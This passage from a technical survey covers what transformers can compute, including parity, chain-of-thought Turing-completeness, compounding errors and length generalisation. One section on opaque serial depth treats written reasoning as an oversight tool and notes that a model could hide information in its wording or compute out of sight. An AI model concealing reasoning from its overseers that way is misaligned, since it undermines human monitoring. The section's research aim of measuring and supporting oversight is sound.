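
where $n$ is now the length of the prompt. It also requires $L$ to be small, at most about $\log\log n$. One more layer makes the task easy. A model with $L+1$ layers can solve it even if its size grows only as a power of $\log n$. An encoder needs only around $\log L$ layers, because its early tokens can read the question and the pairwise method works again.

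### All of GPT-2's layers

Here too $d$ is the width of one head, so $Hdp$ for GPT-2 is $25 \times 64 \times 32$, or 51,200. The exponent $2^{-4L}$ shrinks extremely fast as layers are added. For a model with GPT-2's heads but only two layers, the exponent is 1/256, and the theorem applies to prompts of at least

$$51{,}200^{256} \approx 10^{1{,}206} \text{ tokens}$$

For all 48 layers, the required length is a number with about $3 \times 10^{58}$ digits. The task sizes that Chen and colleagues use in their proof give a shorter length than the theorem's summary formula, but it is still a number with about $2 \times 10^{46}$ digits.

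With a window of 1,024 tokens, the theorem excludes a two-layer model only if $Hdp$ is at most 1.03, which means one head that carries a single one-bit number. Chen and colleagues also follow the common assumption that $p$ is at least $\log n$, or 10 bits here, and even that model doesn't meet it. The bound therefore excludes no two-layer model at this length.

The mismatch comes partly from what theorists count as a small model. Chen and colleagues call a transformer small if $Hdp$ grows more slowly than any fixed power of the text length. GPT-2's $Hdp$ is fifty times the length of its window, so each token can receive far more bits in one layer than the window has tokens. A communication bound becomes informative when the text is long compared with the number of bits the heads can carry.

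Later work has extended the theorem but has not made it practical. Arunachalam and colleagues used it to find a function that a constant-depth transformer can compute only if its width grows as a power of $n$. Very shallow quantum circuits followed by one AND gate can compute the same function. Their bound is somewhat weaker than the original because their function is more general. They report that almost all known lower bounds on transformer width come from communication arguments.

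The theorem covers only a single pass. Chen and colleagues point out that a one-layer transformer can compose all $L$ functions if it writes each intermediate result into the text, because it can then use each result as the query for the next lookup.

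## When the model may write before it answers

All the bounds so far apply to a single forward pass. In January 2019, five months before Hahn's paper went online, Pérez, Marinković and Barceló proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* that transformers are Turing-complete, meaning that for every Turing machine, some transformer carries out the same computation. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, with a finite set of states and a head that moves along an unlimited tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Turing machines can compute parity, so a transformer with hard attention can compute it too if it may run as many passes as it needs and read its own output each time, as Pérez and colleagues allow. Hahn's proof that such a transformer cannot compute parity applies only to a single pass.

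### One pass for each step of a machine

The network has one layer that reads the input and three that produce the output. Each output records the Turing machine's current state and the symbol under its head, and each pass works out the next record. The first output layer uses the current record to look up which symbol the machine writes, which way its head moves and which state it enters. The second adds up all the moves to find the head's new position. The third finds the most recent step at which the head was at that position and copies the symbol the machine wrote there. The network can therefore reconstruct the one tape cell it needs from its past outputs, without storing the tape.

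This takes very little width. For a machine with $|Q|$ states and $|\Sigma|$ symbols, each vector has $2|Q| + 4|\Sigma| + 11$ numbers. Some universal machines, which can run any program written on their tape, have only four states and six symbols, so 43 numbers are enough. GPT-2 has 1,600. The generous assumptions are elsewhere:

| | Hahn's proof about PARITY | The Turing-completeness proof | GPT-2 |
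|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | One | As many as the computation needs | One per written token, each reading at most 1,024 tokens |
| Attention | Hard, one position per head | Hard, averaging over ties | Soft |
| Bits per number | Any number | No limit | 16 or 32 |

The extra passes are not enough by themselves. Pérez and colleagues show that without position codes their network responds only to the proportions of the symbols in its input. The strings "ab" and "aabb" are both half a's, so the network must treat them alike however many passes it makes, even though the first has an odd number of a's and the second an even number. Position codes stored at a fixed precision take only finitely many values, which amounts to a larger alphabet, so the same argument applies. The proof is therefore consistent with the claim by Dehghani and colleagues that a transformer with finite precision is not universal.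 This limit hardly matters within a real context window, since 32 bits can label about four billion positions.

### Running parity

Parity shows most simply what the written steps do. After reading 10110, the model writes the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on, with 1 for odd and 0 for even:

| Bits covered | 1 | 10 | 101 | 1011 | 10110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token written | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

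The model can find the parity of a string by writing a running parity, one token per bit, so that the last token is the answer. Each pass depends on only two tokens: the latest one, which is the parity just written, and the next bit of the string, which is always the same number of positions back. One attention head can fetch the bit, and the feed-forward network can compare it with the parity. A string of a thousand bits takes a thousand of these updates, and the final answer still depends on every bit.

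The written token acts like the state in a recurrent network. It re-enters the transformer at the first layer and can be processed by all 48 layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero.

Writing out the running parities takes a lot of computation to flip a bit, since GPT-2 does about 3 billion arithmetic operations per token, roughly two for each parameter. The bits and the running parities also have to share the context window, so GPT-2 could handle only about 512 bits this way, compared with 1,024 for the pairwise method in a single pass.

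### What each length of chain adds

How much a model gains depends on how the number of tokens it writes grows with the input length $n$. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out many of the results below in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, and Li and colleagues made the result for short chains more precise.

| Tokens written before the answer | What the model can compute |
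|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC0 |
| A multiple of $\log n$ | Still nothing outside TC0 |
| A multiple of $n$ | Every regular language, but nothing that needs much more than $n^2$ time |
| Up to any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly P (polynomial time) |
| No limit | Everything a Turing machine can compute |

Short chains don't raise the bound on what the model can compute, because a circuit can try them all at once. If the model writes $\log_2 n$ tokens for an input of $n$ tokens, and each written token is 0 or 1, there are only $n$ possible chains. For an input of 1,024 tokens, that means 1,024 chains of ten tokens. A separate block of gates for each chain checks whether the model would have written each token after the ones before it. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs that chain's answer. The blocks work in parallel, so the circuit's depth stays constant. Merrill and Sabharwal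 gave the slightly looser bound L for this case, and Li and colleagues proved the TC0 bound for numbers with a fixed decimal point.

As with the other circuit bounds, the circuits are unrealistically large. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about $10^{47}$ chains of ten tokens. That number counts as polynomial because it is roughly $n^{15.6}$, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that ten written tokens would be useless to a real model.

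A model can simulate any machine with a fixed set of states if its chain is as long as the input, because it can write the new state after each symbol. It can therefore track the positions of five books as they are moved around a shelf, which a single pass cannot do for arbitrarily long lists of moves if TC0 and NC1 differ. Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this task. Without a chain, the models were mostly about 20% accurate, no better than guessing among five positions. With a chain, they learned the task well even with few layers.

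The proof that transformers with polynomial chains solve exactly the problems in P has two parts. A computer can simulate the transformer in polynomial time, because running $t$ passes over an input of length $n$ takes about $(n+t)^2$ small calculations. Conversely, the transformer can simulate a Turing machine by writing one token per step. This simulation is similar to the one in the 2019 proof, but it uses numbers of only logarithmic precision.

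The hard part of that simulation is looking up a tape cell. Attention averages, so a head that adds up the machine's moves gets the sum divided by the number of tokens. If the machine is at cell 3 at both token 6 and token 12, the head gets 3/6 and then 3/12, two different values for the same cell. In Merrill and Sabharwal's solution, the network also computes 1/6 and 1/12. The pairs (3/6, 1/6) and (3/12, 1/12) point in the same direction, so layer normalisation makes them identical by rescaling them to the same length. A head can then find the earlier visit by matching vectors. GPT-2 lacks three things the proof uses: averaging hard attention, a mask that hides the current position as well as later ones, and a layer normalisation that can act on part of a vector.

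Li and colleagues simulate a circuit instead. Each written token is the output of one gate, and the position code specifies which gate comes next and where its inputs are. A circuit with $T$ gates takes $T$ tokens, with a constant number of bits per number. But the table of position codes contains the circuit, so each input length needs a different network.

### Soft attention

All these proofs of Turing-completeness use hard attention. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues gave the first proof for soft attention in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025), which appeared at a conference in 2026. This is the same Hahn who proved the limits in 2019.

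Soft attention is bad at looking up an exact cell but good at counting, so the proof uses it to simulate a counter machine. A counter machine has a few counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero, and it is as powerful as a Turing machine. To compute parity, the machine repeatedly subtracts two from the number of 1s and accepts if it reaches zero. The model writes a "subtract" token each time, so it can always recover the counter's value as the number of 1s in the input minus twice the number of "subtract" tokens. With four 1s, it writes "subtract", "subtract", "accept". With three 1s, the counter goes from 3 to 1 to −1, no rule applies, and the machine rejects the string.

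Counts do not record order, so this method cannot recognise palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions. To recognise arbitrary languages, Jiang and colleagues add a relative position code, which changes attention scores according to the positions of the two tokens. The model then writes filler tokens until the length of the whole text, written in binary, contains the pattern of the input. For an input of $m$ symbols, the text must reach at least $2^{m+1}$ tokens. An input of ten symbols needs more than 2,000 tokens, about twice GPT-2's context window, and an input of a hundred needs about $10^{30}$.

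The theorem therefore establishes what is possible in principle but gives almost no information about the resources needed in practice. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) restates results of this kind for machines with limited time and memory, which is more useful for judging a real model. Jiang and colleagues found that small transformers could learn chains for arithmetic tasks such as recognising primes. They trained the models on inputs of up to 100 symbols, and with suitable position information the models were still at least 99.7% accurate on inputs of 300.

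### How long the chain must be

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that, for several tasks that need written steps, a short summary of the steps is not enough. With hard attention, a chain that computes the parity of $N$ bits must grow at least in proportion to $N$, so writing the running parity after each bit is as short as possible, up to a constant factor.

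The proof extends Hahn's restrictions. Suppose a restriction on a million bits leaves 900,000 free, and each token the model writes then depends on at most 100 of the free bits. A chain of 1,000 tokens depends on at most 100,000 of them. Fixing those bits too settles the whole chain and the answer, while 800,000 bits are still free. As in Hahn's proof, the model must then be wrong on some input. The argument does not assume that the model has to read each bit in turn, an assumption that would be false for an easy language such as $1^*$.

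For any regular language, a hard-attention transformer either needs no chain of thought or needs one that grows in proportion to the input. Amiri and colleagues also prove linear bounds for finding the median of a list and for computing the middle digit of a product. The usual school method for multiplying two $N$-digit numbers takes about $N^2$ written steps, but they use the Fourier transform to construct a chain of about $N \log N$ steps. For numbers with 1,000 binary digits, that is roughly 10,000 steps instead of a million, ignoring constant factors.

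Filler does not work as a substitute for written intermediate steps. If the model may write only dots before its answer, the dots carry no results back to the first layer, so the computation is still one pass over a longer text. To compute parity this way, a hard-attention model would need more dots than any fixed power of $N$.

These bounds are worst-case and apply only to hard attention. They do not carry over to soft attention, since Chiang and Cholak's network computes parity with no chain. At GPT-2's size they do not require any chain either, because the constants from Hahn's proof are so large that the minimum length is less than one token. The experiments are more informative about ordinary lengths. Transformers that Amiri and colleagues trained on strings of up to 500 bits still succeeded when they wrote only every second or third running parity, but not with much shorter chains.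 It is an open problem whether some other kind of transformer could learn to use a chain that grows more slowly than the input.

### The window and the silent steps

Real models also have a finite window. GPT-2 has about $10^{4{,}814}$ possible full windows. If the surrounding program always picks the top-scoring token, each window has one successor, so the text must eventually stop or repeat. A laptop is finite in the same way and isn't considered weak for it, but GPT-2's limit is tight because a simulation that keeps every step in the window runs out of room after about a thousand steps. Longer windows, or notes that the model saves outside the window and reads back later, raise this limit.

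The limit on work that the model does without writing holds up best. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) turned this limit into a measurable quantity in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They work at Google DeepMind and are interested in oversight. If a model has to write down its long chains of reasoning, people can read them.

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation that a model can do without passing through a step that people can interpret. One first marks the interpretable points, normally the prompt and the written tokens. The stretch of computation between them is a function $f$, and its depth is

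$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C} \; \max_{P \text{ in } C} \; \text{length}(P)$$

Here $C$ ranges over the circuits that compute $f$ and have a size polynomial in the number of parameters, and $P$ ranges over the paths through each circuit. A gate may add or multiply two numbers, or apply a simple function to one. Since each gate can add only two numbers, adding up 1,600 numbers takes 11 steps. Counting steps this way avoids arguments about what counts as a layer.

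Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds on its depth from the network's own circuit. For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the bound at the longest input is 4,490 for the smallest model they analysed and 11,662 for the largest. The formula for the largest is $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$, where $T$ is the length of the text, so doubling the text adds only 20 steps.

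The figure of 11,662 can rule out a task only if there is also a proof that the task takes more steps. The parity of 1,024 bits, for example, takes ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim that some problems, including a standard form of planning, need great depth, but this claim relies on unproved conjectures.

The measure is more useful for comparing designs. In a recurrent network, the opaque depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. If a transformer feeds its final vector back into the first layer instead of writing a token, the depth is multiplied by the number of these hidden steps. If the transformer can keep vectors in a memory that lasts from one conversation to the next, the model's size and the length of the text no longer bound the depth.

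A model's opaque serial depth depends on which intermediate steps count as interpretable. DiffusionGemma drafts many tokens at once and revises them in up to 48 rounds. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its depth at 256,000 tokens is at most 23,571 if the drafts count as readable, close to the 21,235 of a comparable Gemma 4 model. If they don't, its depth is up to about 48 times as large, though the model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a fixed rule based on whether an intermediate step has its roots in natural language. Even readable text can mislead, because a transformer can in principle hide information in its wording.

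### Which tasks need many steps

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that progress on many important problems in reasoning, decision making and the modelling of physical systems requires more steps in sequence, and that more parallel computation is not enough. For example, a solver can fill in many squares of an easy Sudoku independently, but extra processors help little with a hard one because each square depends on others.

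They call a problem parallel if circuits of polynomial size can solve it with a depth that grows no faster than a power of $\log n$, and inherently serial otherwise. Being inherently serial is a stricter condition than being beyond one pass. For example, tracking five books is probably beyond a fixed number of layers, but it still counts as parallel because of the pairwise method.

The clearest example is Rule 110, in which a row of cells changes step by step and each cell's next value depends only on its own current value and those of its two neighbours. Eight rules define the system, yet it can simulate any computer. Unless every problem solvable in polynomial time can also be solved quickly in parallel, which few theorists believe, there is no general shortcut for predicting a distant row. The claim that mathematical questions are inherently serial is still a hypothesis.

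Liu and colleagues accept that a problem may be serial in general while most cases in practice are easy, and that a parallel method may approximate the answer well enough. They also distinguish the architecture from the model, which they define as the architecture plus the procedure that runs it. The transformer architecture is confined to TC0, but a transformer that writes a chain of thought is not. Their hypothesis is therefore a reason to let models write more, and it doesn't predict that language models will fail.

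### Computation per token

Some later arguments against language models overlook this distinction. In *Hallucination Stations* (2025), Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka estimate that one pass takes about $N^2 d$ operations for a prompt of $N$ tokens and a model of width $d$. They argue that if a task needs more operations than that, the model cannot do it correctly and will hallucinate, and that the model also cannot check another system's answer when the check needs too many operations.

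The premise holds if the model must answer in one token. The time hierarchy theorem, from complexity theory, guarantees that for any computation budget, some tasks need more, so no training will let such a model do every task.

One of their examples is multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices, which takes about $n^3$ multiplications by the usual method. The prompt contains $2n^2$ numbers, so the work grows as $N^{1.5}$, where $N$ is the prompt's length, and this is slower than the budget grows. GPT-2's window has room for two 18 × 18 matrices and their product, if each number is one token. The whole product takes 5,832 multiplications, and the formula allows about 1.7 billion operations for a full window. The model writes the answer one entry at a time, and each entry needs 18 multiplications. GPT-2 may well get the product wrong, but lack of computation would not be the reason.

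Sikka and Sikka argue that models that reason in writing are still limited, because each step allows the same limited amount of computation and there are too few steps for hard tasks. The limit on each step does not by itself rule out a long task, which can consist of easy steps, as parity does. A shortage of steps is a real constraint, but it depends on how much computation is available. It is most serious for tasks that need exponential work, such as listing all ten billion strings of ten symbols from an alphabet of ten, which any computer would have to write out in full.

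Tools weaken the argument further. A model can write a short program that multiplies matrices of any size and have an ordinary computer run it. Checking an answer also often takes much less computation than finding it. For example, anyone can confirm the factors of a large number by multiplying them. Sikka and Sikka are right that some checks are hard, such as confirming that a delivery route is the shortest possible. But a model that cannot finish such a check can write that it couldn't, so complexity theory doesn't show that a model will hallucinate whenever it cannot compute the answer. Sikka and Sikka also mention combining language models with other components as a remedy.

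### Compounding errors

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in talks from 2023 that long outputs are themselves the problem. Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable answers, and that there is no way back. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is still acceptable is

$$(1-e)^n$$

If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the probability of a chain with no errors is $0.99^{100} = 0.37$ for 100 tokens and about 0.00004 for 1,000. When a hard task needs a long chain, the extra steps make it possible to solve but also raise the chance of failure.

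Running parity fits this argument well, because one wrong token makes all the later ones wrong until another error cancels it. With 100 bits and a 1% error rate per update, the final answer would be right only 57% of the time. Getting a whole chain of 1,000 updates right with 99% probability would require an error rate of at most about one in 100,000.

However, $e$ depends on training and on the task as well as the design, and the Turing-completeness proofs construct transformers for which it is zero. The formula also assumes that every error is final. In most writing a poor word does not ruin what follows, and a model can correct a wrong step later because the step is still in its input. Suppose that an answer goes wrong with probability 1% at each token and that, while it is wrong, the model corrects it with probability 10% at each token. As the text grows, the probability that the answer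 is correct at a given token levels off at $0.10/(0.01+0.10)$, or 91%.

Repetition also helps, though it uses more tokens. If the model does each step three times and takes the majority answer, a 1% error rate per step falls to about 0.03%, and a 100-step task succeeds 97% of the time. This requires independent errors, and a model may well make the same mistake three times. An outside check, such as running a program or using a proof checker, protects better because it does not share the model's mistakes. If such checks catch 99% of errors and the model then corrects them, a 100-step task succeeds 99% of the time.

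At 10,000 steps, though, the probability is back at 37%. LeCun's formula still applies to undetected errors, and only experiments on trained models can show how common those are.

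## What a transformer can represent and what training finds

Pérez and colleagues showed that transformers are universal if they can run as many passes as they need. Later the same year, in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019) proved a different kind of universality, for a single pass over inputs of a fixed length $n$. For any continuous function that maps $n$ vectors in a bounded range to $n$ vectors, there is a transformer with position vectors that approximates it as closely as one likes, even if each layer has only two heads of size one and four inner units in its feed-forward network.

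Every yes-or-no question about 1,024-bit strings fits this description, including PARITY. On a quick reading, the theorem seems to rule out any architectural limits.

### A lookup table made of layers

The proof builds a lookup table. The first layers round every input number to a grid with spacing $\delta$. Attention layers then give each position a code that depends on the whole input, so the word "I" gets one code in "I am happy" and another in "I am Bob". (These networks have no mask, so the code for "I" can depend on later words.) The remaining layers turn each code into the output the function requires.

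A transformer that stores a table with an entry for every possible input needs on the order of $n(1/\delta)^{dn}$ layers, where $n$ is the number of positions, $d$ is how many numbers each position holds, and $\delta$ is the step size of the grid. For bits, one number per position and steps of 1/2 are enough, which gives $n \cdot 2^n$ layers, or about 10,000 for strings of 10 bits and $10^{311}$ for strings that fill GPT-2's window. Yun and colleagues show that the number of parameters can't be much lower in the worst case, because an arbitrary function can have a different value in each cell of the grid.

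The theorem is compatible with the limits because of the size of the table. Yun and colleagues fix the input length and then choose a network deep enough for it, whereas Hahn fixes the network and then makes the input longer. A network that computes the parity of 10 bits may well fail on 20.

The theorem is almost useless for predicting behaviour. It applies equally to PARITY, sorting and a table of random bits, so we can't use it to predict which of them will be easy for a real model. It also doesn't apply to a network limited to 48 layers, and it shows only that suitable weights exist.

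### Small transformers on formal languages

Proofs of limits can mislead in the other direction, by suggesting that transformers will fail at tasks they can learn. Hahn's proof for hard attention covers nested brackets of a single type, yet small soft-attention transformers learn this language well and can handle strings longer than any they trained on. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) found this in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, where they trained transformers from scratch on 27 formal languages. The networks had at most four layers and vectors of at most 32 numbers. For most languages, the training set was 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols.

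At each step the model had to predict which symbols could legally come next, and a string counted as correct only if every prediction was right. The table compares transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks also used in the Universal Transformer tests. "Longer strings" mostly means 51 to 100 symbols.

| Language | Transformer, training lengths | Transformer, longer strings | LSTM, longer strings |
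|---|---|---|---|
| Two bracket types, each balanced separately | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One bracket type, nested at most two deep | 74.6% | 3.1% | 100% |
| Strings of a's with even length | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| PARITY | 68.7% | 0% | 100% |

The first language allows `([)]` because the two bracket types don't have to nest properly, so a machine needs only one counter for each type. Bhattamishra and colleagues built a one-layer transformer that counts by averaging. If an opening bracket contributes +1 and a closing bracket −1, equal attention to every position gives the number of unclosed brackets divided by the length so far. The trained networks apparently use the same method, since their attention layers' outputs had a correlation of 0.99 with this ratio.

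The second row is a clear case where a prediction based on expressivity is too optimistic. A three-layer hard-attention network can recognise brackets nested at most two deep in strings of any length. Some networks in these experiments had more than three layers, but training still didn't find a solution that worked on longer strings.

The zeros in the table look worse than they are, because a string counts as correct only if every step is right. A model that got 95% of the steps right, with independent errors, would complete only about 2% of strings of 75 symbols. Position vectors also explain some of the failures, because a network that never used position 70 in training has had no chance to learn how to use that position's vector. The best results on brackets came from networks with a mask and no position vectors, and adding standard position vectors lowered accuracy on the longer strings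 to 85.2%.

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger experiment, with 20,910 models and 15 tasks. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks tasks by the memory a machine needs to solve them. The lowest tasks need only a finite set of states, harder ones need a stack, and still harder ones need a tape that the machine can read and write anywhere. The researchers trained the models on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. They scored the share of output symbols that were correct and reported the best of ten or more runs, which favours the networks.

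| Task | Memory required | Transformer | Simple recurrent network | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | Finite states | 52.0% | 100% | 50% |
| Reversing a string | Stack | 62.3% | 62.0% | 50% |
| Sorting symbols | Tape | 91.9% | 27.9% | 20% |
| Binary multiplication | Tape | 52.2% | 50.0% | 50% |

The Chomsky hierarchy is a good guide to which tasks recurrent networks can learn. Simple recurrent networks handled the tasks at the bottom level, versions with an added stack handled most of those at the next, and versions with a tape handled most of those at the top. The hierarchy is a poor guide for transformers, which failed on PARITY, near the bottom, but succeeded at sorting, near the top. To sort symbols from a small alphabet, a network only has to count how often each one occurs, and attention is good at that.

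Delétang and colleagues suggest that more data and larger transformers may not be enough to overcome these failures. They tested only strings longer than any in training, so their experiment doesn't show whether this holds for lengths seen in training.

### Shortcuts that training finds

Transformers look much more capable when the test strings are as long as the training strings. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) trained networks similar to GPT-2, with 1 to 16 layers, to simulate 19 finite-state machines. The network read 100 symbols and had to output the machine's state after each one. It trained on at most a million sequences, far too few to memorise the task. For every machine, the best run was more than 99% accurate on new sequences.

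These machines included PARITY and the tracking of five objects. A network with 16 layers cannot process 100 moves at a rate of one per layer, so it must have learned what Liu and colleagues call a shortcut, a solution with far fewer layers than symbols. The pairwise method is one shortcut, and it needs seven levels here. Some machines have even shorter ones. For example, two layers are enough to track a robot that moves left or right along a line of squares and stays put when it hits a wall, because its position depends only on where it last touched a wall and how it has moved since. In a network trained on this task, Liu and colleagues found attention heads that picked out the most recent contact with each wall.

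Li and colleagues later got accuracy close to chance on the five-object task without a chain of thought. Part of the difference may be due to how much help the models got during training. When Liu's group hid most of the intermediate states during training, their transformers no longer learned a good solution to this task, while LSTMs still did. Luck also matters, since the 99% figure is generally for the best of 20 runs, and in some runs accuracy fell as training went on.

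The learned shortcuts also generalised poorly to inputs unlike the training data. For PARITY, the network seems to count the 1s and then use a memorised list of which counts are even. In training, each bit was 1 with probability one half, so about 99.8% of the 100-bit strings had between 35 and 65 ones. A million such strings would almost certainly include none with 80 ones, so the network would have no example from which to learn that 80 is even. Its accuracy fell on strings with unusual counts and fell sharply on longer strings, while an LSTM stayed perfect on both.

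Whether a transformer "can do parity" therefore depends on the test. A network with a shortcut is nearly always right on strings like those it trained on. But it hasn't learned the rule a person would give, and this shows up as errors on different strings. Liu and colleagues got transformers to learn the step-by-step rule by having them write down each state and favour recent tokens in attention. These networks stayed accurate on longer strings.

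### Why sensitive functions are hard to learn

Chiang and Cholak built a transformer by hand that computes PARITY, which shows that suitable weights exist, but they noticed that a small change to one of those weights greatly increased the error. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), Hahn and Rofin prove that every transformer for PARITY is sensitive to small weight changes in this way once the strings are long enough.

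Their theory uses average sensitivity, the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped on their own, averaged over all strings of length $n$. For PARITY it is $n$, because flipping any bit changes the answer. For FIRST, which returns the first bit, it is 1. MAJORITY returns whether more than half of the bits are 1, so a single flip matters only when the numbers of 0s and 1s are equal or nearly equal, and its average sensitivity is about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$. For 1,024 bits these values are 1,024, 1 and about 26.

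A very sensitive function needs some way to enlarge tiny differences, and layer normalisation can do this when it divides by a standard deviation close to zero. Hahn and Rofin prove that

$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[B^2\big] \;\ge\; \frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{\sqrt{n \log n}} - \frac{H}{n}$$

Here $B$ measures how much the layer normalisations together can enlarge a difference, $H$ is the number of heads, and $C$ depends on the size of the weights. The right side grows with $n$ for PARITY, so the weights or $B$ must grow too, but it stays small for MAJORITY and FIRST.

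At 1,024 bits, the right side is about 12 for PARITY and 0.3 for MAJORITY. These values do not constrain GPT-2, because $C$ contains an exponential of the width. If the relevant norms of the query and key matrices add up to just 1 over all the layers after the first, that exponential is about $10^{2{,}779}$. Like Hahn's earlier bounds, the inequality matters only for much longer strings.

The second theorem concerns what happens when the weights change slightly. Add a random vector of length $\rho$ to all the weights except the position vectors, and let $S_{\rho,n}$ be the mean squared change in the output, where the correct answers are +1 and −1. For a sufficiently wide network $T$ that computes its function exactly,

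$$\lim_{\rho \to 0}\, \liminf_{n \to \infty} S_{\rho,n} \;\ge\; \liminf_{n \to \infty} \frac{\text{average sensitivity of } T}{n} - \text{a small term}$$

The small term shrinks exponentially as the width grows. For PARITY the right side is close to 1, the error of a network that always answers 0, halfway between yes and no. So the change to the weights ruins the network on long enough strings, however small the change is. It disturbs the near-zero standard deviations, which collapses the enlargement that PARITY relies on.

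This makes the solution hard to find, because training moves the weights in small, noisy steps towards lower error and is more likely to settle in a broad region of good weights than in a tiny one surrounded by bad weights. It also helps explain the failures on longer strings, since a network whose weights are slightly off may do well on 30 bits and still fail on 300.

Hahn and Rofin tested the idea on strings of 4 to 30 bits, training ten networks for each function and length. As the strings got longer, the solutions for PARITY became steadily sharper, meaning that small changes upset them more easily. The solutions for MAJORITY and FIRST were orders of magnitude less sharp and hardly changed with length. During training on 25-bit PARITY, the error suddenly dropped to zero just as the sharpness jumped. Hahn and Rofin discarded runs that never learned the task, so these results don't show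 how often training finds a solution.

In another test, they generated random yes-or-no functions of 10 bits and trained a network on only some of the 1,024 possible strings. The function the network used for the remaining strings was less sensitive than the true one. When a model instead wrote out the running parity, which has low sensitivity at each step, the solutions stayed flat even at lengths around 300.

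The theory explains both ways that predictions from expressivity go wrong. Transformers can express PARITY, but only with sharp solutions, while FIRST looks hard according to Hahn's Lemma 5 but is easy to learn. The theorems cover networks without a mask, whereas GPT-2 has one, and they describe the region around a solution rather than the course of training. The theory also doesn't explain every failure. Recognising brackets nested at most two deep seems no more sensitive than recognising brackets with no depth limit, but Bhattamishra's transformers did much worse on it.

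### Tasks with a short program

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) conjectured in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that a transformer trained on a task will probably handle longer inputs than it saw in training if a short program solves the task at every length and the training examples are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on them.

The program must be written in RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. The language has no loops, because a single pass has a fixed number of layers. A program can compare two positions or move to the next one, but it cannot calculate with positions, for example to find the middle of the text. A transformer could learn such calculations for short texts, but its position vectors would probably not support them on longer ones.

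Counting has a short program. The model receives two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and must write 2, 3, 4, 5. At each step it reads the last number it wrote, stops if that is the end point, and otherwise adds one. Networks trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect on sequences of 100. Zhou and colleagues could not find a short program for PARITY, and their networks did no better than chance on strings five bits longer than those in training.

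Copying shows how much a small change in a task can matter. If no symbol in the text repeats, the model can find the symbol it has just written, look at what came after it in the original and write that next. Networks trained on texts of up to 40 symbols copied texts of 50 perfectly. If the text contains only a's and b's, the symbol the model has just written occurs in many places, so the model has to keep track of its position instead. On this version of the task, the networks failed on texts longer than those in training.

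Zhou and colleagues then used the conjecture to improve results, a stricter test than explaining known ones. In ordinary addition, the model writes the leftmost digit first, but that digit can depend on a carry that starts at the far right. Writing the answer backwards removes this problem, and labeling the digits means the model doesn't have to calculate their positions. With both changes, most networks trained on numbers of more than 40 digits could add 50-digit numbers perfectly, even with the longest possible carries. Networks with the labels but the normal digit order failed on those carries, but training on more examples with long carries fixed this.

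Intermediate text helped when it made each step simpler. With labels and a running parity, all the networks trained on strings of up to 40 bits succeeded on 50 bits. But when the task was finding the most frequent symbol, a scratchpad that required sorting symbols made the results worse, as the conjecture predicts.

The weakness of the RASP-L conjecture is that it is informal. Nobody has a general way to find the shortest program for a task, so when a short program seems not to exist, it may be that nobody has thought of one. Zhou and colleagues also say they cannot predict how far beyond the training length a model will succeed.

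### Counting programs and a proof

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) replaced RASP-L with C-RASP, a language precise enough for proofs. A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that meet a condition, add and subtract these counts, and compare them. One version also allows conditions on nearby positions and on regular patterns, such as every second position.

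These operations are enough to check whether brackets of one type are balanced, which requires only counts and comparisons. Huang and colleagues prove that no program using only these operations can compute PARITY, because it requires the remainder after dividing a count by two. The prediction for PARITY therefore rests on a proof and no longer on a failure to find a program.

They also prove that an idealised learner succeeds on every task with a C-RASP program. For each $n$, the learner looks at all the transformers that are correct on every input up to length $n/2$ and picks one with nearly the lowest complexity score. The score adds up the layers, heads, precision and size of the weights, and penalises attention that depends on the exact distance between far-apart positions. Once $n$ is large enough, the transformer it picks is correct on all inputs up to length $n$, because the score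 leaves only a finite number of algorithms to choose from. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, and the learner rules it out once the training inputs are that long.

Real training doesn't check every input or minimise this score, so the experiments are important. Huang and colleagues found C-RASP programs for 13 of 17 regular languages and proved that the other four have none. They then trained networks on all 17, using strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. The networks succeeded on the 13 languages with programs and failed on the other four.

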